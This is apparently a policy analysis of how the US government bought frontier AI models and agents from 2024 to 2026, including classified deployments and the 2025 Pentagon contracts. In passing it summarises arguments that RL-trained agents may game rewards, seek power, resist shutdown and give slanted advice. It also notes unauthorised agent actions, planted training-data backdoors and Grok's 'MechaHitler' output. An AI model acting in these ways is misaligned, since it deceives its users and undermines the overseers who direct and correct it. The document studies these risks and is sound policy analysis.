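# Government and national-security purchases of frontier AI agents, 2024 to 2026

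## What a purchase can show about the AI a government wants

Between 2024 and 2026, governments, above all the US government, became customers of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The main sellers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The buyers include the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), the intelligence agencies and many civilian offices. Much of the work they use the models for is clerical, but *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets for the strikes on Iran in February 2026.

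Developers now train their strongest models to work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting without a person's approval of each step. Some safety researchers would prefer a less agentic model for high-stakes work, even if it is less capable. It is unclear whether anyone would buy such a model. Government purchases could provide evidence, though a government could plausibly prefer either kind. An intelligence agency has more to lose than a marketing firm if its model acts on its own, but also if its model is weaker than its rivals'.

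### From pretraining to agents

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been adapted to a particular task.

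Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings of the model's answers or, in outcome-based RL, from success at the task itself, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Every leading reasoning and agent model now goes through outcome-based RL.

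*ProCredit* (2026) describes the standard way to train an agent. The agent attempts the same task several times, making a sequence of tool calls each time. Each attempt gets a single reward at the end, based on the final state of the environment, and training compares the attempts with one another. If every attempt fails, the agent has nothing to learn from. A step that only looked something up also earns as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

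Rewarding an agent for the final result may be blunt, but it suits long tasks, which require a reliability that is hard to get from imitation alone. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, the chance of a slip is the same at every step, and any slip makes the task fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 0.99^300 of its tasks, or about 5%. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 74%. Real agents recover from some of their errors, and rewarding the final result encourages this because an attempt that recovers still earns the reward.

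Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, measured the gain from training one model to work at a computer's command line, where the longest tasks took 300 or more tool calls. Before this training, the model completed 43.8% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Supervised training raised this to 49.4% and RL then raised it to 64.0%, so RL accounted for about 15 of the 20 points gained.

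That only roughly measures how much a model loses without RL. Yang and colleagues do not show that their starting model had only been pretrained, so 43.8% may not be the score of an RL-free model. The reward that worked also counted how many checks an attempt passed. When they rewarded only complete success, the model never beat its supervised version. One would also expect RL to help most with command-line work, so an analyst who wants a second opinion on a report might lose much less by using a model without RL.

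Researchers also disagree about what RL adds. Some of the work that *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reviews finds that outcome rewards improve on the base model, while other work finds that RL mostly sharpens it, so that good answers it could already produce come up more often. The paper's theoretical result also shows how much depends on the base model, since in the worst case any post-training method may need exponentially many reward checks to improve on it significantly. If the sharpening view is right, a model with little RL still has much of the ability latent, and a user could recover some of it by sampling many answers and checking them. Going without RL would then sacrifice less ability than the benchmark gap suggests.

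### The case for less agency

The objection to outcome-based RL is that it rewards results, and developers cannot specify every unacceptable way of achieving them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that gaps in a reward invite behaviour that satisfies its letter but not its purpose. Even with a perfect reward, a model may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in use. The paper adds that staying switched on and acquiring power help with almost any goal, so a capable enough agent will tend to do both. It gives war and medicine as examples of areas where rising stakes will call for trustworthy AI.

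The problem also applies to models that only give advice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that when training rewards outputs for their downstream effects, it selects for outputs that influence events instead of just answering the question. A general who asks whether an operation will succeed wants a probability, but the model may instead give the kind of reply that earned reward in training.

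Bengio and colleagues propose instead a predictor that learns from a fixed body of data and is not rewarded for anything that happens after someone uses its answers. Separate, auditable code does any planning the system needs and withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse. The system must also separate facts from reports of what someone claimed, and for this crucial step they have specified only requirements, not a working algorithm. They think pretraining on human writing plausibly passes on human drives too, so by their account, leaving RL out of an ordinary model's training would not remove every source of the danger.

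A defence official could reply that a weaker adviser is dangerous too. A model that overlooks a missile launcher in a satellite picture can get people killed even if it has no goals. The strength of this reply depends on how much less capable the safer product would be, and so on exactly what the product is.

### The conservative tier and its look-alikes

A conservative tier is a hypothetical line of models that a developer would deliberately make less agentic, using little or no outcome-based RL, and sell as safer but somewhat less capable. It is much less ambitious than Bengio's predictor, because each model would be an ordinary pretrained model with one part of the usual training reduced or left out. Two products that governments can already buy look rather like it.

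The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, filters and web access. An agency that buys only a chat window, without tools, gets a real safeguard, since a model without access to files cannot delete them. But the model has still been trained with the usual reinforcement learning, so it may still give slanted advice, and an administrator can turn the tools on later.

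The other is an older model. It is weaker than the current one, but its developer was usually trying to make the most capable model it could at the time. Models from before late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, had far less outcome-based RL. An agency that bought one in early 2024 got a model with little RL because nothing else was for sale. An agency that still runs one in 2026 may be cautious or may be waiting for paperwork.

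Buyers would have trouble telling these products apart even if they wanted to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. Buyers cannot easily ask for less reinforcement learning when sellers do not say how much they used.

### How the US government buys AI

The Pentagon bought prototype work from OpenAI in 2025 through an other transaction agreement (OTA), a contract that falls outside most ordinary procurement rules. Officials negotiate the terms from scratch. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that these deals grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition track.

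OTAs leave little record of the alternatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that they are exempt from many rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing, though the law still asks for as much competition as possible. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to protest, and protests are one way outsiders learn what a buyer turned down. GAO adds that if a prototype project was open to competition and succeeded, the Pentagon can give the production work to the same company without competing it again.

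A sum in a headline may be a contract's ceiling, which is the most it can pay, rather than its obligation, which is the money the government has committed. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) gave the OpenAI agreement's ceiling as $200 million and its obligation at signing as just under $2 million. HigherGov, which compiles procurement data, still showed an obligation of $2.0 million, or 1% of the ceiling, in a record last modified on 31 March 2026.

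Security rules then narrow the list of products. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the requirements for cloud services, through which most users reach a frontier model. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires Pentagon offices to select only services with a provisional authorisation, a formal finding that the service meets the department's security standards. Each authorisation is for a particular impact level, based on how sensitive the data are. FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, after a merger eliminated levels 1 and 3. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive but unclassified data. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* includes information from national security systems in this category. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, started at IL5.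 IL6 covers data classified up to secret, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes an IL7 for "highly restricted data".

Classified networks have no open connection to the public internet, so a company has to get its model installed and approved inside them. In March 2026 Toh and Ayoub could name two models, Claude and xAI's Grok, that the Pentagon had certified for its classified systems since mid-2025. They also note that defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and that the military's inventories of AI are secret. The public may therefore never learn about some of the purchases that would best show what AI the government wants.

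### What a choice reveals

Economists call the inference from purchases to wants "revealed preference", an idea that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. What a purchase shows depends on the options the buyer actually had at the time. If the buyer chose A when B was also available, the purchase shows that it preferred A to B on the terms offered. If B was not available, the purchase shows only that the buyer preferred A to its other options, and its only other option may have been to buy nothing.

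Here, B has to pass a slightly stricter choice-set test. It must have been on offer, the buyer must have known how it differed from A, and neither price nor access can have determined the choice.

In a hypothetical case, an agency has 50,000 tasks a year for an AI system. In the first year, the only authorised model is A, which costs $10 million, finishes 80% of the tasks and does something nobody authorised in one task out of 1,000. The agency buys it. The purchase shows only that the agency prefers A to no model, so it would be a mistake to report that the agency "chose an agent".

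In the second year a conservative model, B, is also on offer. B costs $7 million, finishes 60% of the tasks and does something unauthorised in one task out of 10,000. The agency has seen all these figures, and it buys A again. Price cannot explain this choice, because B is cheaper. The choice shows that the agency is willing to pay an extra $3 million and accept about 50 unauthorised actions a year, rather than five, to get 10,000 more finished tasks.

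If the agency had bought B, its reason would be less clear, because it might have wanted the safety or it might have wanted to save $3 million. Only a purchase of B at the same price as A, or a higher one, would show that the agency valued the safety more than the lost capability.

The second-year result may not show what the agency prefers. If B has no authorisation for the secret network where the agency works, the agency could not have chosen it. If the seller published completion rates but no figures on unauthorised actions, the agency did not know what it was turning down. If A's maker cut its price to a dollar to win the account, the agency may have chosen A only for the price. The agency might also buy both, A to write software and B to advise its director, in which case its preference depends on the use.

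B's absence from the market is also weak evidence. Developers may have asked about demand and found none, or they may never have asked because they build one model for all their customers, of whom governments are a small part.

When a purchase is ambiguous, the buyer's stated reasons can help explain it, though press releases deserve the usual skepticism. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four frontier AI contracts and said they were for developing "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025). This is decent evidence that the office wanted agents, but not that anyone had offered it a conservative tier.

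Four questions are therefore worth putting to any of these purchases:

- What was on offer to this buyer, on this network, at that date?
- What did it choose: a different model, a restricted interface, or an older version?
- What did it give up, whether in capability, money, safety or control?
- What reason did it state?

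## The first classified deployments and the weapons laboratories, 2024 to mid-2025

In May 2024, GPT-4 was the only frontier model that was a candidate for US intelligence analysts' top-secret work, and it was still awaiting accreditation. By August 2025, scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories were using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning. Nobody sold a conservative tier in those fifteen months, but a cautious user could roughly approximate one by keeping the old chat model instead of upgrading.

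### Chat models on classified networks

Microsoft switched on its isolated GPT-4 service for US intelligence on 2 May 2024. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the company had spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the service. The model ran on a government-only network with no connection to the internet. It was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them, because Microsoft wanted to prevent secrets in one person's question from appearing in an answer to someone else.

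These restrictions protected information and had nothing to do with how agentic the model was. GPT-4 was a chat model because OpenAI had nothing more agentic to sell in 2023. OpenAI pretrained it, then used reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers, and has published little else about its training.

The buyers gave speed as their reason. The CIA already had a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work, and Sheetal Patel, an assistant director there, had told a conference in April 2024 that the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence would win a race. No agent was on offer, so their choice shows only that the agencies preferred GPT-4 to having no model.

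Accreditation then took most of a year. Microsoft announced in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), on 16 January 2025, that the OpenAI service could handle top-secret work. The model it named was now GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor. According to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025), DISA approved the service for sensitive unclassified data in September 2024 and for secret data in early February 2025.

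On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on a classified network through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to those agencies. Palantir's system was accredited for secret data (IL6), and Amazon supplied the cloud. Anthropic had trained Claude 3 with human feedback and with a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. It has not disclosed how much outcome-based RL it used to train Claude 3.5.

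The companies listed uses such as sifting large amounts of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly, "while preserving their decision-making authorities". But Palantir's private-sector example was an insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude, to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours. Palantir said it was now offering the government the same advantage.

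A chat model trained with little outcome-based reinforcement learning can still become an agent if a software company gives it tools and lets it run. An agency that kept Claude 3.5 to avoid agents would therefore also have had to refuse what Palantir was building on top of it. Anthropic later added Claude Gov, a line of models built for government users, and in 2026 the Pentagon moved to remove Claude from its systems.

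### The laboratories turn to reasoning models

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs and still helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal. On 30 January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado would move to a classified network and also serve two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

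The agreement did not specify a model version. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model", o1 being the company's first full reasoning model. The laboratory received o3, which OpenAI had not yet released when the agreement was signed. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), published by Vox, reported that OpenAI staff brought the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security.

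OpenAI had used RL to train o3 to reason at length before answering and to decide when to use tools, such as web search or programs it wrote itself. This made it much closer to an agent than GPT-4 was, but Los Alamos staff seem to have used it as a chatbot. According to Vox, they typed questions to it from their desktop computers, on a system with no link to the wider internet.

Accounts differ on when the classified work began. Vox reported that Venado moved to the secure network in August 2025, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that o3 was now running there. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the weapons laboratories, referred only to "o-series" models in its parallel announcement. When Los Alamos made its announcement, o3 was at most about four months old, but it was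 no longer OpenAI's newest model, since GPT-5 had come out three weeks earlier.

Venado had been supporting unclassified research on materials, disease and the electricity grid, and Vox reports that its move to the secure network cut off a number of projects. Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work, partly to make up for the loss.

The Los Alamos agreement specified OpenAI's o-series, so the laboratory may have chosen a reasoning model over a chat model. I think this is the closest thing to a real choice in the period. The laboratory was unusually well placed to make it, because its staff had already helped OpenAI assess o1's reasoning and the national laboratories were using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications. OpenAI also offered a chat model, GPT-4o, which Microsoft had announced was cleared for top-secret work two weeks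 before the Los Alamos deal. However, that clearance followed the intelligence agencies' rules, and nuclear weapons data have rules of their own, so the laboratory may not have been able to use Microsoft's cloud for weapons work.

Two months later, Jason Pruet, the head of its AI office, explained why. When Dickman (2025) asked him in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* how OpenAI's new reasoning models made him feel, he answered, "Like we're behind." He called general-purpose machine reasoning a seminal advance. He also said that nobody fully understands the technology, that thoughtful people see enormous risks to humanity in it, and that managing those risks might take international agreements. The remedies he had in mind were scientific understanding and diplomacy, not a milder model. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director in the same office, told Vox that he had never discussed the odds of an AI catastrophe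 with colleagues.

Even so, the choice shows that Los Alamos wanted better reasoning, not how much reasoning it would give up for a lower risk of unauthorised behaviour. Nobody had offered it that trade, since GPT-4o was an older and generally weaker product that OpenAI did not market as the safer one.

It is less clear whether Livermore was running Claude on a classified network. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced that the laboratory was extending Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, after a pilot and a March event at which about 3,200 of them tried it. The uses ranged from fusion research and writing code to analysing data after a nuclear or chemical release. Anthropic said that collaboration could "potentially" span classified and unclassified projects.

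Anthropic also did not name a model. Its newest at the time were the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, which can answer immediately or reason first. Turning the reasoning off would have given a Livermore scientist quicker answers from the same RL-trained model, so that setting is not a conservative tier either. Livermore has since moved further towards agents. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* describes nearly 100 of its students, mentors and staff practising with agentic tools on technical work.

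### Whether anyone kept the chat model by choice

The models' ages suggest that high-stakes users took newer models once these became easy to get, which is evidence against a preference for older ones.

| Model and place | Arrival | Public release | Age on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, top-secret cloud | 2 May 2024 | March 2023 | Up to 14 months |
| Claude 3 and 3.5, secret-level system | Early November 2024 | From March 2024 (Claude 3) and June 2024 (Claude 3.5) | Up to 8 months and up to 5 months |
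| GPT-4o, top-secret cloud | Authorisation announced 16 January 2025 | May 2024 | Up to 8 months |
| o3, Venado | May 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Claude, Livermore | July 2025 | Model not named | About 7 weeks, if Claude 4 |
| GPT-5.2, secret and top-secret clouds | 15 January 2026 | 11 December 2025 | 5 weeks |

The last row falls outside the period but helps explain the earlier ones. Microsoft released GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, on its commercial cloud on 11 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and on the classified clouds 35 days later. In *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026), Microsoft said that government customers had asked for faster access to advanced reasoning. It had a commercial interest in saying so, and analysts content with GPT-4o would have had no reason to ask. Still, the wait for classified access shrank from more than a year to about a month, which suggests that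 engineering and paperwork had kept the older models in use.

Users of Microsoft's government cloud for unclassified work had access to both reasoning models and older chat models. In July 2025, Microsoft's website listed o3-mini, a small reasoning model, along with GPT-4o and the still older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some offices surely kept using the chat models, but they may have done so for reasons unrelated to safety, since GPT-4o could read images and o3-mini could not, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was cheap. Without usage figures and some account of the users' reasons, the list is very weak evidence about whether safety affected their choices.

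Agencies with enough skilled staff could also have built a less agentic model themselves. The January 2025 authorisation also covered a Microsoft service that let agencies run open models, or train their own, on the top-secret cloud. Meta and others had published models that had only been pretrained, and an agency could have taken one of these and added as little RL as it liked. If any agency did this to get a less agentic model, it has not said so publicly. But the project would have been demanding and the resulting model weaker, so an agency that chose not to build a less agentic model might still have been willing to buy one.

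The public record for this period contains no clear case of a high-stakes user keeping a chat model by choice, and no case of such a user turning down a reasoning model sold as the riskier option.

### Scientific advice and human checking

The laboratories describe scientific uses for ChatGPT on the nuclear supercomputer Venado. They design, study and maintain weapons, but the president and the military chain of command decide whether to use them. The August 2025 announcement lists safeguards against biological threats and studies of how plutonium ages, and the NNSA's acting head spoke of analysing diagnostic data and improving the design of experiments. Venado also simulates how a damaged weapon would behave, but it was built to run such simulations with or without a language model.

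Even a model that only gives advice can do harm here. The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in 1992, so its confidence in the arsenal rests on computation, smaller experiments and records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. If a model led scientists to misread those records, no full-scale test would expose the mistake. Bengio and colleagues worry that training can slant a model's advice, and this concern applies as much to a chatbot at Los Alamos as to an agent.

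The checks that the organisations described mostly concern who may use the models and for what. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from its own researchers who hold clearances. For Livermore, Anthropic listed access controls and audit logs, which record who asked Claude a question but not whether the answer was right. Neither of the two Los Alamos announcements about Venado sets out a procedure for checking o3's answers. The laboratory may well have one, since weapons scientists routinely review each other's work. But Gary Grider, who directs its high-performance computing, told Vox that he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

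Los Alamos has been more specific about tools it built itself. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes Prospero, a language model that the laboratory tuned with the chip company Nvidia on 1.3 million documents about fusion. Los Alamos experts cut 600 machine-written questions to 450 and then analysed how well Prospero answered them. The plan is for Prospero to propose an experiment and for scientists to carry it out. Radha Bahukutumbi, the physicist in charge, adapted the usual phrase "human in the loop", saying "we have a human with an AI tool in the loop".

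Terrier, a search tool on the classified network, is more restrictive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) explains that language models summarise and label old weapons documents for it, and that weapons experts can review the labels. When a researcher asks a question, Terrier returns results from the documents themselves instead of a freely written answer. It covers more than two million documents, and its developers had to make sure each user sees only files they are cleared to read. The laboratory deliberately accepted a narrower tool for high-stakes work, which it got by limiting what the system could return, without asking for a differently trained model.

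## The 2025 deals: four defence contracts and near-free civilian licences

In the summer of 2025 the US government began buying from all the leading AI developers at once. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI within a month. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, then got licences from the same four companies for a dollar or less per agency. CDAO said it wanted agents. But it committed only about $8 million of the publicised $800 million, and neither office seems to have had a less agentic product to consider.

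### Agreements to build agents

CDAO's agreement with OpenAI began on 16 June 2025, and the office announced the other three on 14 July. Each was an OTA for prototypes with a $200 million ceiling. The Pentagon's contract notices gave only a broad purpose, to "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both fighting and office work. A CDAO official was more specific in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, saying that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges" and that these would make the forces more lethal and the offices more efficient. In July, CDAO also referred to agentic workflows when describing the work of all four companies.

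An agentic workflow is a job handed to an agent. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* used holiday planning to show how an agent goes beyond a generative model: the model can plan the trip and suggest hotels, while the agent can also book them with your credit card.

The Pentagon's CDAO already had some experience with chat models when it went looking for agents. Through an Army service, it was giving the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Secretary of Defense's office access to many of the latest general-purpose models, and it had built others into its data platforms. These agreements are therefore better evidence of what the buyer wanted than the GPT-4 deployment of 2024, when intelligence agencies had nothing more agentic to buy.

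But the phrase doesn't specify how the developer trained the model. CDAO could have asked for workflows built on models that predate reasoning models, as the insurer's agents that Palantir advertised in 2024 were. Those older models would probably have failed more often on long jobs, so an office that asks for long workflows will tend to get heavily RL-trained models whether or not it cares about the training.

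None of the four companies promised a particular model. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that the work "could include all of our services". Anthropic mentioned its Claude Gov models and Claude for Enterprise. CDAO wanted "the most advanced AI capabilities U.S. industry has to offer". Taken literally, this press-release wording rules out a deliberately second-best product.

### Whether the Pentagon invited anything milder

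The closest thing to a public list of what CDAO wanted to buy is a call it published in spring 2025, the *FRONTIER AI STRATEGIC FOCUS AREA*. From 1 May, companies could respond by submitting a five-minute video pitch to the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online catalogue of products that defence offices can buy. The call does not mention the four agreements, so its connection to them is an inference. But the OpenAI agreement began less than seven weeks after submissions opened, and procurement records describe all four as competed through a "program solicitation", which is consistent with the call.

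CDAO defined a frontier model as one "near the cutting-edge of performance" on well-known public benchmarks or on similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. The definition did not consider how often a model takes unauthorised actions. A model that fell well behind on the benchmarks would not have qualified, even if it never took an unauthorised action.

However, a company with a less agentic model close to the leaders could also have answered the call, because CDAO's examples of frontier AI included "large pre-trained models" as well as agents. CDAO also asked for safety tools, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring software and frameworks for assessing risk. It listed these under "critical enablers", along with ready-made templates for prompts and agents. A buyer adds all of these around a finished model, and CDAO did not ask developers to change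 the training to make the model itself safer.

A new line of models would have been at a disadvantage in any case, because CDAO said it might prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks.

An agreement can be labelled "competed" even if CDAO did not weigh several bids and turn some down. According to Tradewinds, a product satisfies the competition rules, including those for OTAs, once a panel has accepted its video into the marketplace. The records for the four agreements list the number of bidders as "not applicable", so they do not show whether anyone pitched a less agentic product. CDAO also did not have to rank the four big developers, since it signed with all of them.

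Probably no vendor proposed a less agentic model, because none was selling one, so the agreements fail the choice-set test. Still, CDAO was offering up to $800 million and could have asked for one, and its call for proposals was the obvious place to do so. It asked for guardrails and monitoring but didn't mention less agentic models, which is mild evidence that it was not seeking less agency in 2025.

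### What the companies agreed to do

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that led the Pentagon to release more than 400 pages in 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on these pages, which cover the original agreements and later amendments. Officials redacted much of the text.

The documents are also not entirely reliable. *The Intercept* had asked for only final, signed documents, and none of the pages is marked as a draft. But its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer first confirmed that one document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon and OpenAI now say that this document, including its request for models with "minimal refusal rates", was a draft.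 Language that recurs in all four companies' agreements is more reliable because it is less likely to come from a draft.

The companies first had to find uses for their models, then build prototypes with the military. OpenAI said its project would "scope" and prototype possible applications. Its examples were mostly administrative: helping service members get health care, searching data on weapons programmes and purchases, and defending networks. According to The Intercept, all four agreements refer to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This means the companies would try a model on a real problem, see where it fell short, and adjust it.

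"Autonomous systems" can mean anything from a supply drone to a weapon. OpenAI said at the time of the award that its policies ruled out using its tools to develop or use weapons. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told *The Intercept* that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the developers say they have set.

The agreements also made the companies advisers. Under an information-sharing clause, the Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and what was coming next, and comment on its AI strategy. Under its agreement, Google would "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an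 imagined crisis and decide how to respond at each stage.

The sellers helped write the Pentagon's strategy, so its later purchases are weaker evidence of its own preferences. A developer with no conservative tier to sell has little reason to tell the Pentagon that one is possible. If the Pentagon later insisted on the most capable agents, that may have been partly due to the developers' influence.

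Another task was "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own coming models. The stated aim in the contracts was to "avoid strategic surprise" and mitigate the risks. So the Pentagon expected the next models to bring new dangers. It asked for early warning but, as far as the released pages show, did not ask for a model with fewer of those dangers.

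Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to having the sellers do the forecasting. She told *The Intercept* that this was a conflict of interest, and that the companies had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and favoured risks that suit them, such as an arms race. The conflict exists whether or not one shares her view of existential risk, because a company that found its next model too dangerous for military use would lose a sale.

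### One per cent of the ceiling

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that by 31 March 2026 the sum the Pentagon obligated to OpenAI on signing had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, while the end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027. The record showed no further money even though the two sides had amended the agreement in February 2026 to cover classified networks. The Pentagon may have funded that work through another contract, for instance with a cloud company, or the money may not have reached the record yet.

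The other three companies got the same initial sum. HigherGov lists $1,999,998 each for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase LLC (*HQ08832590015*), which by elimination must hold the xAI agreement. These records date from August 2025, so they would not include any later Pentagon commitments. The four known obligations total just under $8 million, against ceilings totalling $800 million.

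The $2 million obligation equalled less than two hours of income for OpenAI, which was claiming $10 billion in annual recurring revenue when it signed, according to Breaking Defense. The attraction must have been the prospect of later work. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that the project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". If the prototype succeeded, OpenAI could get that agreement without a new competition.

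If prototypes are judged by whether the people who tried them found them useful, the test will tend to favour agents. Users see at once that an agent has finished the paperwork. They are much less likely to notice that it takes an unauthorised action once in a thousand jobs, and a trial of a few hundred jobs may well include no such action. A conservative product that finished less of the paperwork would look worse in such a trial, even if it were the better choice over several years. A developer that released a conservative tier in 2027 might find that the production contract had already gone to someone else.

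For the Pentagon, $2 million over two years could pay for a small team of engineers but not for a department-wide service. An office that spends this much on each of four agents is testing whether it wants them. According to the public record, the Pentagon has not paid $800 million for agents, a sum that would suggest much stronger demand.

OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payment came from another part of the Pentagon, US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. Cyber Command gave the company a one-year agreement in October 2025 and, according to HigherGov, obligated the full $3.5 million. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, notes that this was about 75% more than CDAO's obligation. The official description is just "AI platform training", which may mean lessons for staff, so even this sum may be a poor guide to the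 price of a model.

Poulson also explains why such agreements are easy to miss. OTAs fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so they do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. An older database did list them, but in February 2026 it began redirecting visitors to a site that requires a login. Finding no later obligations is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for an ordinary contract.

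### Whether the awards outran testing

Soon after the July awards, reporters asked CDAO what it had done to check that the models were safe for military use. An official replied in writing that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout. The official declined to add to this answer. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* printed it in full.

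Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that proper testing takes much longer than the awards had taken. She noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing, and thought the four models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. Besides wrong answers, she worried that outsiders might extract secret data from a model the military had trained on it, or might have planted a hidden flaw in the training data that would appear only in certain situations. She also thought small errors in routine office work could build up and lead to decisions that harm civilians.

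Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, was more sympathetic to the project. He was happy for staff to experiment, but said that anyone using the models in operations needs reason to trust them, based on tests by both the companies and the government. He could not understand why the official had avoided the words "test and evaluation". He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government examine the models far more closely. Anthropic replied that it does not share its weights, and cited its "rigorous safety testing" and a certificate for responsible AI management. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

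The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an agreement to build prototypes is a way of testing, and that $2 million per company is a cautious amount to spend. Its task force had also studied generative AI for almost 18 months, finishing in December 2024, and recommended extensive precautions. Breaking Defense found that distrust remained widespread, and that the Marine Corps had told its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

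This defence is incomplete, because the task force finished only months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so most of what it studied must have been chat models. Telling a marine to verify every output makes sense for a chat model, which produces a text and waits, but an agent may have taken 50 actions before anyone reads its report. CDAO planned to learn about the risks of agents by building some. That is all right if it keeps them away from real operations until it has learned enough, but it did not promise to do so in its answer to DefenseScoop.

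Days before the July announcement of xAI's award, the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed a change that xAI had made to the model's standing instructions, and said it showed how easily a company can steer what its model tells the military. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a letter, in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), that raised Grok's misinformation and antisemitic posts, xAI's access to sensitive data and Elon Musk's time in government. CDAO included Grok, although a buyer that put predictable behaviour first would have had good reason to leave it out or at least wait.

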